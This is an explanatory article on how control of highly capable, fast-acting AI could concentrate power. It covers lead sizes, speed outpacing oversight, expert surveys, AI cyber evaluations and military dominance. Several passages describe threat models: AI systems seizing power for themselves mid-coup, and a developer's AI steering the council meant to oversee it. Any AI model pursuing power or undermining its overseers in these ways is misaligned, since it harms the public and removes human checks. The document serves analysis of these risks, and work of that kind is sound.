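# Concentration of power through control of a highly capable, fast-acting AI

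## What does it mean for one actor to control a highly capable AI?

Concentration of power through artificial intelligence is the prospect that a company, a government or a small group inside one of them comes to control AI systems so capable that nobody else can check what it does with them. Writers on AI governance usually discuss it alongside the worries that AI systems might act against the people who run them and that a few technology firms might dominate the market. It overlaps with both, but its distinct concern is what an owner can do without anyone's consent when the AI does roughly what the owner wants. Speed makes this worse because the AI can act faster than its supervisors, who work through meetings and hearings.

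Suppose a defence ministry owns an AI system that can plan a complete cyber campaign in a day. It maps a neighbour's electricity grid, finds the weak points, writes the intrusion code and predicts the likely responses. The neighbour's planning staff need four months for the same work. A parliamentary committee supervises the ministry and meets once a week. Between two meetings, the system produces seven plans, which would take the neighbour more than two years, and the minister puts three of them into effect. The committee can ask about all seven plans but can only stop the remaining four. The minister has gained power at the expense of both the committee and the neighbour, even though nobody in the ministry has broken a law or lied to the committee, and the neighbour has not lost a war.

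The minister has gained power, the ability to settle what happens even over other people's objections. Power is accountable when its holder must explain its use to others who can stop, reverse or punish it. The committee can still demand explanations and perhaps punish the minister, but it has lost much of its ability to stop the minister's actions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the same relation in terms of "variety", meaning the range of actions open to someone. Voters constrain a government by narrowing the range of things it can do and still stay in office. A government can narrow the voters' range in return, for instance by restricting speech, and AI tools that only the government has would give it an advantage over them.

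A single actor is any company, state, or small group inside either that decides how to use the AI. The minister and a few aides are one such group. Their system is a strategic AI, which means it matches or exceeds top human experts at tasks that help an actor gain power, such as planning, weapons research, hacking and persuasion. The companies most likely to build one are the frontier developers, which train the most capable models of the day or ones close to them.

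By late 2026, those companies run their models as agents as well as chatbots. An agent receives a goal and works through many steps with little help, writing and running code and operating other software. Its owner can run a great many copies at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that the best models of early 2023 did little better than guessing on hard science questions, and that two years later the best models outscored people with doctoral training. Models have improved since. Ability still varies by task, so a system may count as strategic AI for hacking but not for running a war. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) cautions that many catastrophe scenarios depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated.

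### The argument in five premises

The argument for worrying about the minister, or about a company in the same position, runs through five claims.

1. **One actor can get far ahead.** If AI systems do the research that improves AI, each better system speeds up work on the next, and the first developer to reach that point may pull away from the others.
2. **The lead converts into power over rivals.** Better planning, hacking, weapons or economic growth lets the leader get its way with other companies or states.
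3. **AI removes the leader's need for human cooperation.** Machines take over work that used to require thousands of willing soldiers, officials or engineers.
4. **Speed defeats supervision.** The AI's owner acts before overseers have understood the last action, or acts so often that they can examine only a fraction.
5. **Existing institutions do not make up the loss.** Courts, legislatures, elections and competitors fail to restore the checks that have gone.

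Rose Hadshar makes a version of this argument in *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile for the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. Her version relies most on the claim about cooperation. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Anyone who needs that many people has to keep them convinced that the work is at least acceptable. An AI workforce needs no convincing, and the owners of the best systems would have the best workforce.

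The profile includes a fictional scenario that shows how the claims could fit together without any dramatic seizure of power. In 2029 a company called Apex AI builds a system that matches human scientists at AI research. The US government responds by merging the country's AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex takes three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict collapse and China overtaking the US, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could take over the council openly but have no need to. The scenario is not evidence that this will happen, but a real council might share the same weakness of relying on the AI it oversees for information about that AI.

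Any one of the five claims can be false while the others are true. 80,000 Hours lists reasons why power might stay dispersed, and these count against different claims. If automating AI research produces only a weak feedback loop, laggards catch up and nobody gets far ahead, but a government with average AI could still use it to replace its soldiers and clerks. If leaders distrust their AI, they will keep people in important posts, however large their lead. If regulators and voters respond in time, the claim about institutions is false, and a large lead becomes much less alarming.

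Much of the argument does not depend on world domination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. It is reasonable to doubt that anyone will get such a lead, but that doubt does not weaken the claims about cooperation, supervision and institutions. An AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI to do what formerly needed the cooperation of many people, requires superiority only over whoever guards the capital. Even if many other states had equally good AI, it would make little difference to the citizens of the country where the coup took place.

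### Obedient AI, escaped AI and market share

Discussions of AI and power often conflate three problems that have different causes and call for different safeguards. If a general uses a fleet of AI-controlled armed drones to remove an elected government and the drones follow orders, the danger comes from the general. If the drones carry out the coup and then stop following the general's orders too, people have lost control of the AI itself. If one company sells most of the world's drones, that is market concentration, which may be bad for customers even if no one uses the drones to seize power.

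Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the obedient drones from the escaped ones by how the harm begins. Misuse by people can start with a system that works exactly as its makers intended, whereas autonomous misalignment involves an AI that pursues objectives at odds with its makers' and escapes weak containment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also separates misuse from misalignment, and adds "systemic" risks, which emerge from AI's place in society without any one actor intending them. It classifies power concentration as a systemic risk. That fits a slow drift of wealth towards the owners of AI, but it fits the general's coup poorly, because the general intends every step. The coup is misuse under the paper's own definition, which is people deliberately using AI to cause harm.

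Market concentration is the easiest of these to measure. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through developers' programming interfaces. The paper's concern there is that a fault at one supplier could affect many companies at once. A large market share does not amount to unchecked power, because customers can change supplier, competitors can cut prices, and a court can fine the firm. It becomes relevant to concentration of power when the company uses its revenue to buy political influence or keeps its best model for itself. 80,000 Hours observes that companies already use some models without releasing them to the public. This is exclusive access, meaning the use of an AI capability that rivals, overseers and the public do not have, and sales figures do not measure it.

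The danger from an unchecked owner depends on the AI largely doing what its owner says. A ruler who replaces the army with machines relies entirely on their obedience, which is unwise if they are unreliable. 80,000 Hours counts fear of misaligned AI (AI that does not pursue the goals its makers intend) among the things that might deter power-seekers. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that if someone told AI systems to take over a country and they handed the power back to that person, this would be evidence that alignment was going well. But the commenter added that someone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to monitor it, which would make it very easy for a misaligned system to seize power for itself.

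The danger of a person using AI to seize power and the danger of an AI seizing power itself are distinct but not independent. An attempted human takeover could turn into an AI takeover halfway through. Research that makes AI more obedient reduces the chance that it escapes human control, but also makes it more useful to someone trying to seize power. Nobody can safely assume that one danger is negligible and concentrate on the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence on misaligned power-seeking, which judged that extreme confidence is hard to justify, whether that the existential risk is large or that there is none.

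### Three kinds of speed

The claim that speed defeats supervision bundles together three problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The most familiar kind of speed is the speed of a single decision. A decision cycle is the loop of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, and an actor who completes it in minutes can act before a slower opponent or overseer has time to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the effect of haste by imagining the last hundred years happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours.

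An AI can propose more actions than people can properly check, even when no single decision is urgent. Suppose the ministry's AI proposes 400 actions a day, and checking one carefully takes fifteen minutes. Checking them all would take 100 hours a day, which is full-time work for about a dozen people. If the ministry has only three, they will either examine a sample or approve most of the list on trust. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, makes the second option more tempting. Longer deadlines would not help, because the backlog would grow by the same amount every day.

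The speed at which the AI itself improves also matters, mostly for laws and institutions. By the time a committee has learned to supervise this year's system, the ministry may have replaced it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years, because AI research effort could grow much faster than human research effort. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive labour of AI systems was growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans on their estimate of early 2025. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development.

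People and their institutions would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to one in which technology advanced at its usual rate while everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which must announce its advisory meetings at least fifteen days ahead. Its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine came almost a month after the trial results, despite efforts to hurry during the pandemic. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers might help officials decide faster, though a person still has to read the advice.

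Sienicki and Sienicki write the problem as a difference between two quantities:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) is the capacity of AI systems to take consequential actions at time t, and C_control(t) is the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor and interrupt them. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap between them, G, widens. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, as the paper acknowledges, so the formula is less precise than it looks. A widening gap does not prove that control has failed, because existing safeguards may have margin to spare. Equally, a constant gap may already be unsafe. The practical question is whether the committee can still recognise a dangerous plan in time to stop it.

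### How experts rank the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. For each risk, participants spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming the world carries on as it is, and once assuming companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 80 people rated "power centralization".

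Power centralization came fourth of the 24 by average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (of 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | The same, with mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Only two hundredths of a point separate first from fourth in this group, so the order means very little. The last column shows that the panel thought mitigation would cut the danger from competitive dynamics (developers and states racing one another) by more than half, and the danger from power centralization by somewhat less. One participant explained that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes the process self-reinforcing. When experts from all specialisms picked the three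 risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralization. Only weapons and cyberattacks were picked more often, at 26.8%.

The 18% is an average of personal judgements, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 25%, and should not be read as a forecast of AI-enabled dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues warn that subject specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may also be more worried than their colleagues. "Catastrophic" covered global democratic collapse and authoritarian lock-in, but also more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The category is wider than control by a single actor. Its full name is "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" and its description includes rising inequality, so experts worried about a coup rated the same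 item as experts worried that a few shareholders would keep the gains from automation.

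## How far ahead of everyone else could one developer or state get?

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for complete world domination. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises his reasoning. Whether one project gains this advantage depends on how far the second project trails it, compared with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In the historical races Bostrom looked at, the runner-up was a few months to a few years behind. A rival six months behind stays close to the leader throughout a twenty-year takeoff, but if takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes before that rival begins.

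Bostrom also considered a takeoff that keeps speeding up. The second project may then start its own takeoff before the first has finished, and still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence. The gap narrows if ideas spread easily or if a government regulates the leader or seizes its gains, and widens if being ahead makes it easier to stay ahead. Grace adds that a very capable AI need not give anyone an advantage. A company's AI might outperform the rest of humanity, but if thousands of customers with different aims each run their own copy, no single actor controls all that ability.

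Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote a dissenting note for the same guide. He argued that new technologies usually spread because they are more useful when widely used, so their owners sell or lease them. He also argued that a small group with better tools would still do research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the tools made up for its size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. One reader replied that the team might only need to beat the world's armies, which are a small part of the economy. Christiano answered that somebody with an army would more likely confiscate such a firm's assets. This answer is weaker when the leader is a state, which already has an army.

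### Could a slower takeoff be enough?

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) argues that one project could get a decisive lead even in Christiano's kind of future, which is, in Christiano's phrase, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Assuming such a future, Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

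He starts from military history. Warships improved so quickly after 1850, he says, that one ship of a new type could defeat the combined fleets of the type it replaced. He thinks that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of thirty years earlier. His example is the Germany of 1939 against the world of 1910. No country ever got thirty years ahead of its contemporaries. But if progress were 10 to 100 times faster, thirty years of it would take between three years and just under four months, and a lead of that length is much easier to imagine.

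Kokotajlo argues, against the usual objection, that a project can pull ahead without out-innovating the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project makes discoveries and either hoards them or publishes them for everyone to use. Suppose the leader makes 12 private discoveries a year and each of ten rivals makes 10. After three years the leader has 36 private discoveries and each rival has 30, in addition to the published ones they all share. The gap grows every year, even though the rivals together make more than eight times as many discoveries as the leader, because no rival can use another's private discoveries. If discoveries also speed up the search for further discoveries, the gap grows faster still.

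The model shows that a lead can widen, but not that it becomes decisive. If the public stock is 1,000 discoveries, the leader has 1,036 at the end of the third year and each rival has 1,030. If the ten rivals pool their work, they have 300 private discoveries to the leader's 36. Kokotajlo doubts that they could do this, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face, which makes it harder to share than the benefits of a trade agreement. He also argues that a successful coalition would count as just another project. That may be true by definition, but a coalition of twenty governments that can check one another is a much less worrying holder of power than the board of one company.

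The leader also has to keep hoarding its discoveries. Kokotajlo expects research to go far faster while leaks and spying increase only slightly, because they will still depend on people working in ordinary institutions. The USSR had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to make its first bomb. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thinks a whole economy leaks much more than an AI project does. The leader might not have to sell its discoveries to raise money either, since investors or a government could fund it for years.

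Kokotajlo called this an argument by analogy and was not very confident in it. In his closing scenario, a one-year lead shrinks to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. That figure looks too high. Unless progress has become faster by then than the 10 to 100 times he assumed, six months equals 5 to 50 years, and about half of that range is below the 30 years he asked for.

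### What is a four-month lead worth?

Suppose two projects improve at the same rate, each doubling its capability every *d* months, and the follower is *L* months behind. The leader has then completed *L/d* more doublings than the follower, so

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(L/d)

For a lead of four months:

| Doubling time | Extra doublings | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
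| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1/3 | 1.26 |
| 4 months | 1 | 2 |
| 1 month | 4 | 16 |
| 1 week (a quarter of a month) | 16 | 65,536 |

The follower is exactly four months behind in every row. If progress speeds up for both, a lead that hardly matters today could become an enormous advantage, even though the follower is still only four months behind. But once the leader reaches a ceiling, the follower catches up four months later and the ratio returns to one. A huge ratio is therefore temporary, and it matters most if the leader can use those months to do something the follower cannot later undo, such as sabotaging the follower's project.

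The formula leaves out most of what happens between competitors. A follower can shorten the lead, *L*, by copying published methods, hiring the leader's staff or stealing its model. If copying cuts the lead from four months to one, the ratio falls from 16 to 2 at monthly doubling and from 65,536 to 16 at weekly doubling, so copying has to speed up along with research to keep the gap small. Competitors also share suppliers. If both are waiting for chips from the same factories, neither can double its capability every week for long, however good its software. Returns may also diminish, because the easy improvements tend to come first. The leader may slow down when it reaches the hard ones, and the follower may then narrow the gap.

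Capability is also different from power. A developer or state with sixteen times as much research effort as a rival might find a flaw in the rival's computer network much sooner, but that effort alone would not give it sixteen times as many factories or soldiers.

### What if AI does the research?

The cause usually proposed for doubling times as short as the shortest in the table is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that if the trends of early 2025 continue until AI does as much research as people do, the research effort of AI systems will still be growing at least 25-fold a year. This combines a roughly tenfold gain from models becoming more efficient to run with a 2.5-fold gain from additional hardware. At that rate, research effort doubles roughly every two and a half months, so a four-month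 lead would mean about three times as much research effort.

A much larger lead would require improvements in AI software to keep producing further improvements. Most tools do not sustain this kind of feedback. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper office copier, which must have helped Xerox's engineers design its successor, though the effect faded almost at once. The feedback in AI research could also fade if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the effort available to find them.

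Suppose the first doubling of software quality takes eight months, and each doubling gives the project twice as much research effort. If each new doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes six months and the third four and a half, so progress keeps accelerating. If each takes two and a half times as much work, the second takes ten months and the third twelve and a half, so progress slows and there is no explosion. In the accelerating case, a leader four months ahead of its rival is about 1.6 times as capable when the leader completes its second doubling, in month 14, and about 16 times as capable when it completes its tenth, in month 30. These numbers are invented to illustrate Bostrom's accelerating takeoff, but the pattern does not depend on them.

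MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates from several kinds of software which suggest that doubling research effort generally more than doubles performance. They put the odds of an accelerating loop at roughly even. If one occurs, they think it could multiply the efficiency of AI training by an extra factor of a million within a decade. Spread evenly over ten years, that extra growth would multiply the value of a four-month lead by only 1.6, compared with 100 if it all came within one year.

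The loop could also stall for lack of hardware, since researchers, whether human or AI, need computers to test their ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest training runs to grow by about another 10,000-fold before they run into limits on power and other inputs. The loop favours the leader most while the leader keeps its best AI researchers to itself, because selling access to them speeds up its rivals as well.

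### Could one country or company outgrow the rest?

The leader might also pull ahead economically without attacking anyone. Countries' economies have lately grown at roughly exponential rates, and if two countries grow at the same rate their relative sizes never change. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what would happen once AI and robots could do all human work. An economy could then turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output, and growth itself would speed up. Forethought describes each economy with the equation

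Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so bigger economies grow faster. Take a country with 60% of world output that starts out growing at 10% a year, while the rest of the world, trading as one bloc, grows at 6.7%. After five years the country has 67% of world output, after nine years 86%, and just before the end of the tenth year 98%. At exactly ten years the equation gives infinite output, so at best it describes the period before physical limits take over. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly in the first place.

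Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States has about 25% of world output, and if everyone else traded freely, they would outgrow it unless it first passed 50%. Forethought finds it plausible that the US could pass 50%, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the US to about 70%. (A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, it would go from 1:3 to 8:3, which is a 73% share.) The US and its allies together already have more than half. Cutting off trade would be costly, since no country can make advanced chips entirely by itself, but a leader might accept a brief loss in return for lasting dominance.

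Forethought treats copying by rivals as the most serious objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. RAND, the American policy research institute, describes a standard economic view in which rivals invest and imitate until early advantages erode, and the main uncertainty is how long this takes. Forethought gives reasons to expect a lot of copying. American AI companies would want foreign customers, and a German manufacturer might pay for American AI to tell its workers how to build better robots. The robots, and the factories that make the next generation of them, would then be in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It suggests that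 a small group that had seized power might make such an effort, since obedient AI would let it control the government and much of the economy.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought this conceded too much, for the reason Kokotajlo had given. If China were progressing at 100 times normal speed, ideas would still leak to the US at an ordinary human pace. This seems right for leaks through spies and people changing jobs, but less convincing for products. Anyone who buys a robot can take it apart, and a follower whose AI is only a few months behind can have that AI work on copying it.

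A single company would have a harder time. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then enough factories and machines to produce more than the rest of the world. Forethought values the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion of capital and kept its monopoly for another nine months would have to double its capital every month, to $512 trillion, to pass that total. Forethought estimates that capital would double about once a year soon after AI matched human workers, and at that rate the company would end up with $1.7 trillion. Forethought later raised its odds of a company outproducing the rest of the world, because AI might first go through an intelligence explosion and then build much faster, but still judged it unlikely. The government would also have to stand by while the company acquired an industrial base it could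 use to make weapons.

If a country did get far ahead, it might be able to make its lead permanent by taking control of the solar system's resources. Growth would eventually run into the limits of technology, and other countries could then catch up by copying what the leader had developed. But less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that already controlled the resources in space would still be ahead.

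### How large are the leads now?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 standard tests (benchmarks) into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had the highest score for 352 days. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models held the top score in turn, for a median of about seven weeks and always for less than 100 days. Progress did not slow over this period, and the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

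The seven-week figure makes the race look closer than it was, because it includes times when a company replaced its own top model. Epoch AI's list of record-holders from September 2024 to June 2026 contains 13 models, but the record passed from one company to another only five times. Going by release dates, OpenAI had the top model for 596 of the 635 days before Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the record on 9 June 2026, and Google had it for the other 39.

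OpenAI's margin was usually modest, though. When it released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the best rival model on the list, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, scored about six points lower. OpenAI had passed that score eleven weeks earlier. Claude Fable 5 then beat GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point. That is well within the margin of error, but Epoch counts any increase as a change at the top.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them, limit how long a published capability stays exclusive. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. This estimate uses a lenient test, which counts an open model as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the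 lag is six months. The average gap of eight points equals about seven months of progress at the recent rate.

The gap between countries is slightly wider. In Epoch AI's comparison, every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven.

At the 25-fold annual growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, a lead of four to seven months amounts to about three to seven times as much research effort. That is a large commercial advantage, but far less than world domination would seem to require. In the fastest version of Kokotajlo's future, however, a lead of just under four months would be enough, and the current gaps are already that long. The measurements therefore count against anyone having a decisive lead now, but they do not rule one out if progress becomes much faster. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay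 that builds on Bostrom's idea, also points out that rivals can converge in what their models can do without converging economically, so close scores would not guarantee a close race in other respects.

### Why might the real lead be longer?

Epoch can score only models with enough public test results, so its index can miss models that developers hold back for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its May 2026 data include AI Co-Mathematician, a Google DeepMind mathematics system that is marked as unreleased and has no index score. Epoch also warns that its estimate may understate how far open models lag, because they tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones.

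Suppose company A finishes a model in January, uses it for its own research, and releases it in June. Company B finishes an equally good model in May and releases it in July. The public sees a lead of one month when the real one is four. In general,

real lead = public lead + leader's delay − follower's delay

where each delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Secrecy can therefore mislead in either direction. If B is the one that waits five months and A releases at once, the public gap exaggerates A's lead.

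Leading developers may wait longer to release their models as AI becomes more useful for AI research. Holding a model back loses revenue from customers, but if the model can help build the next one, the company gains something from every month of exclusive use. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the transition to faster progress. Public scores would then be least informative when each month of lead was becoming more valuable.

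## Would a lead in AI give its holder military dominance?

A lead of a few months matters militarily only if its holder can use it before rivals catch up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could prevent that retaliation too, and so could do what it liked with them. Hacking, new weapons, robot armies and better planning might each contribute to subnuclear dominance. A strategic monopoly is much harder to achieve because the leader would also have to defeat its rivals' nuclear forces.

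### Cyber operations

Hacking needs the least physical production. An attacker needs computers, a way into the target's network and flaws to exploit, and may be able to plan an attack and cause damage within days. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his 2025 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Jim Mitre of RAND asks what the government would do if a developer's next model could match a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. His worst case is a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the victim unable to retaliate with a cyberattack.

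The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to see how much of a cyberattack a model can carry out alone. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

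A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the simulation in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs a power station or a water plant.

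These networks are easier targets than a defence ministry's because the model starts with access to them, no defenders are watching, much of the usual protective software is missing, and the model isn't penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access, but says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

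A state at war would also have to succeed in many places at once. A criminal who fails against one company can try another, but a state that wants to black out a rival's cities and blind its air defences in the same hour may get only one attempt at each, because a failure warns the defender. If it must break into ten networks and has an independent 60% chance with each, its chance of getting into all ten is about 0.6%. With a 99% chance at each, that rises to about 90%. An improvement in reliability that matters little to a criminal could therefore make a large military operation feasible.

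OpenAI's strongest claim so far about a model's hacking ability concerns GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the classification on 1 September, the first time OpenAI had given it to any model. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

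- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions at first. This restriction is a sensible precaution, but it also creates exclusive access to a capability that a government might want for itself.

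*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the tests, reports more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. On separate tests of evasion, which an attacker would need to stay hidden until the right moment, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and its predecessor 51%. Astra may well meet OpenAI's definition and still be unable to disarm a well-defended state.

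Defenders can use the same models as attackers. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems, and found and fixed several. But defenders without access to the best closed models may have to wait for comparable open-weight ones, which trail by about seven months on the cyber test The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

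The effects of even a successful cyberattack are mostly temporary, the political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. A state that disables its rival's communications has to follow up with force before the rival repairs them. Fearon adds that when neither side can be sure its own systems are uncompromised, both have a reason to avoid complicated operations, which might discourage war slightly. But if one side could clear its own networks and disable its rival's at the same time, he thinks its ordinary forces could gain a great deal, at least for a while.

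### New weapons and mass autonomous forces

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might produce better drones, unusual electromagnetic pulse devices for destroying electronics, or weapons that nobody has yet imagined. But even an excellent design has to go through testing, manufacture and training. The Manhattan Project took just under three years, from 1942 to 1945, with almost unlimited priority. Fearon argues that each stage involves thousands of small decisions by people with conflicting interests and private information, and that a cleverer designer does not remove these conflicts.

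Suppose two states develop drones that can fight in swarms without pilots, and one finishes its design four months before the other. Both then need two years to build factories, which turn out 50,000 drones a month. The leader's advantage is overwhelming for its first four months of production, when it builds 200,000 drones and the follower has none. A year later the leader has 800,000 and the follower has 600,000, so the leader has a third more. The follower also has the two years when the leader is building its factories to notice them and prepare jammers, mines and air defences.

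Faster construction would make those four months start sooner but not last longer. To keep a large advantage, the leader would need factories that multiply faster than its rival's. Fearon therefore suspects that AI's most important military effect may be on the defence industry, and that the side that makes its industry radically more efficient will win. That would depend on the quality of the AI and on whether governments and companies are willing to reorganise.

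Fearon guesses that AI-directed drones and missiles would favour the defender, because attackers have to cross open ground to take territory. The recent evidence is mixed. He notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, but also helped Ukraine slow the Russian advance.

### Better strategy and coordination

A state could also use AI to direct the forces it already has. The AI would have to combine reports from satellites, sensors and spies, predict what the enemy will do, and coordinate thousands of units faster than a human staff. This requires reliable communications and units that can carry out the plan, but no new weapons. The AI's advice could be available immediately, but an army might need years to reorganise around it. Mitre says the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than being first to invent it.

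Prediction also has limits that more intelligence does not remove. Fearon gives the example of a general who chooses between routes of attack by tossing a coin in private. No AI can know the result before the order goes out, but the side using the AI could still prepare for both routes if it had enough troops. A harder problem is that wars between major powers are rare and all different, so there is little data on which to test an AI's forecasts, and a commander whose AI is much better than the enemy's may be unable to tell.

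### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate after an attack. To remove that ability, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the other side's weapons before launch, or intercept nearly all of the ones launched. Suppose the defender has 200 warheads and the attacker has the same chance of destroying each one, independently of the others.

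| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that at least one survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 20 | Practically certain |
| 99% | 2 | 87% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 18% |

At 99.9%, the attacker still has nearly a one in five chance of facing retaliation. To be 99% sure that nothing survives, it can miss only about one warhead in 20,000. Destroying a warhead also takes several steps. If the attacker is 99% reliable at finding each one, 99% at reaching it and 99% at destroying it, the combined rate is 97%, and about six of the 200 survive.

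Real failures would not be independent. If the 200 warheads are split evenly among ten submarines and the attacker has a 99% chance of sinking each submarine, it has about a 90% chance of sinking all ten, compared with the 13% chance of complete success in the table's middle row. But if it misses one submarine, 20 warheads survive.

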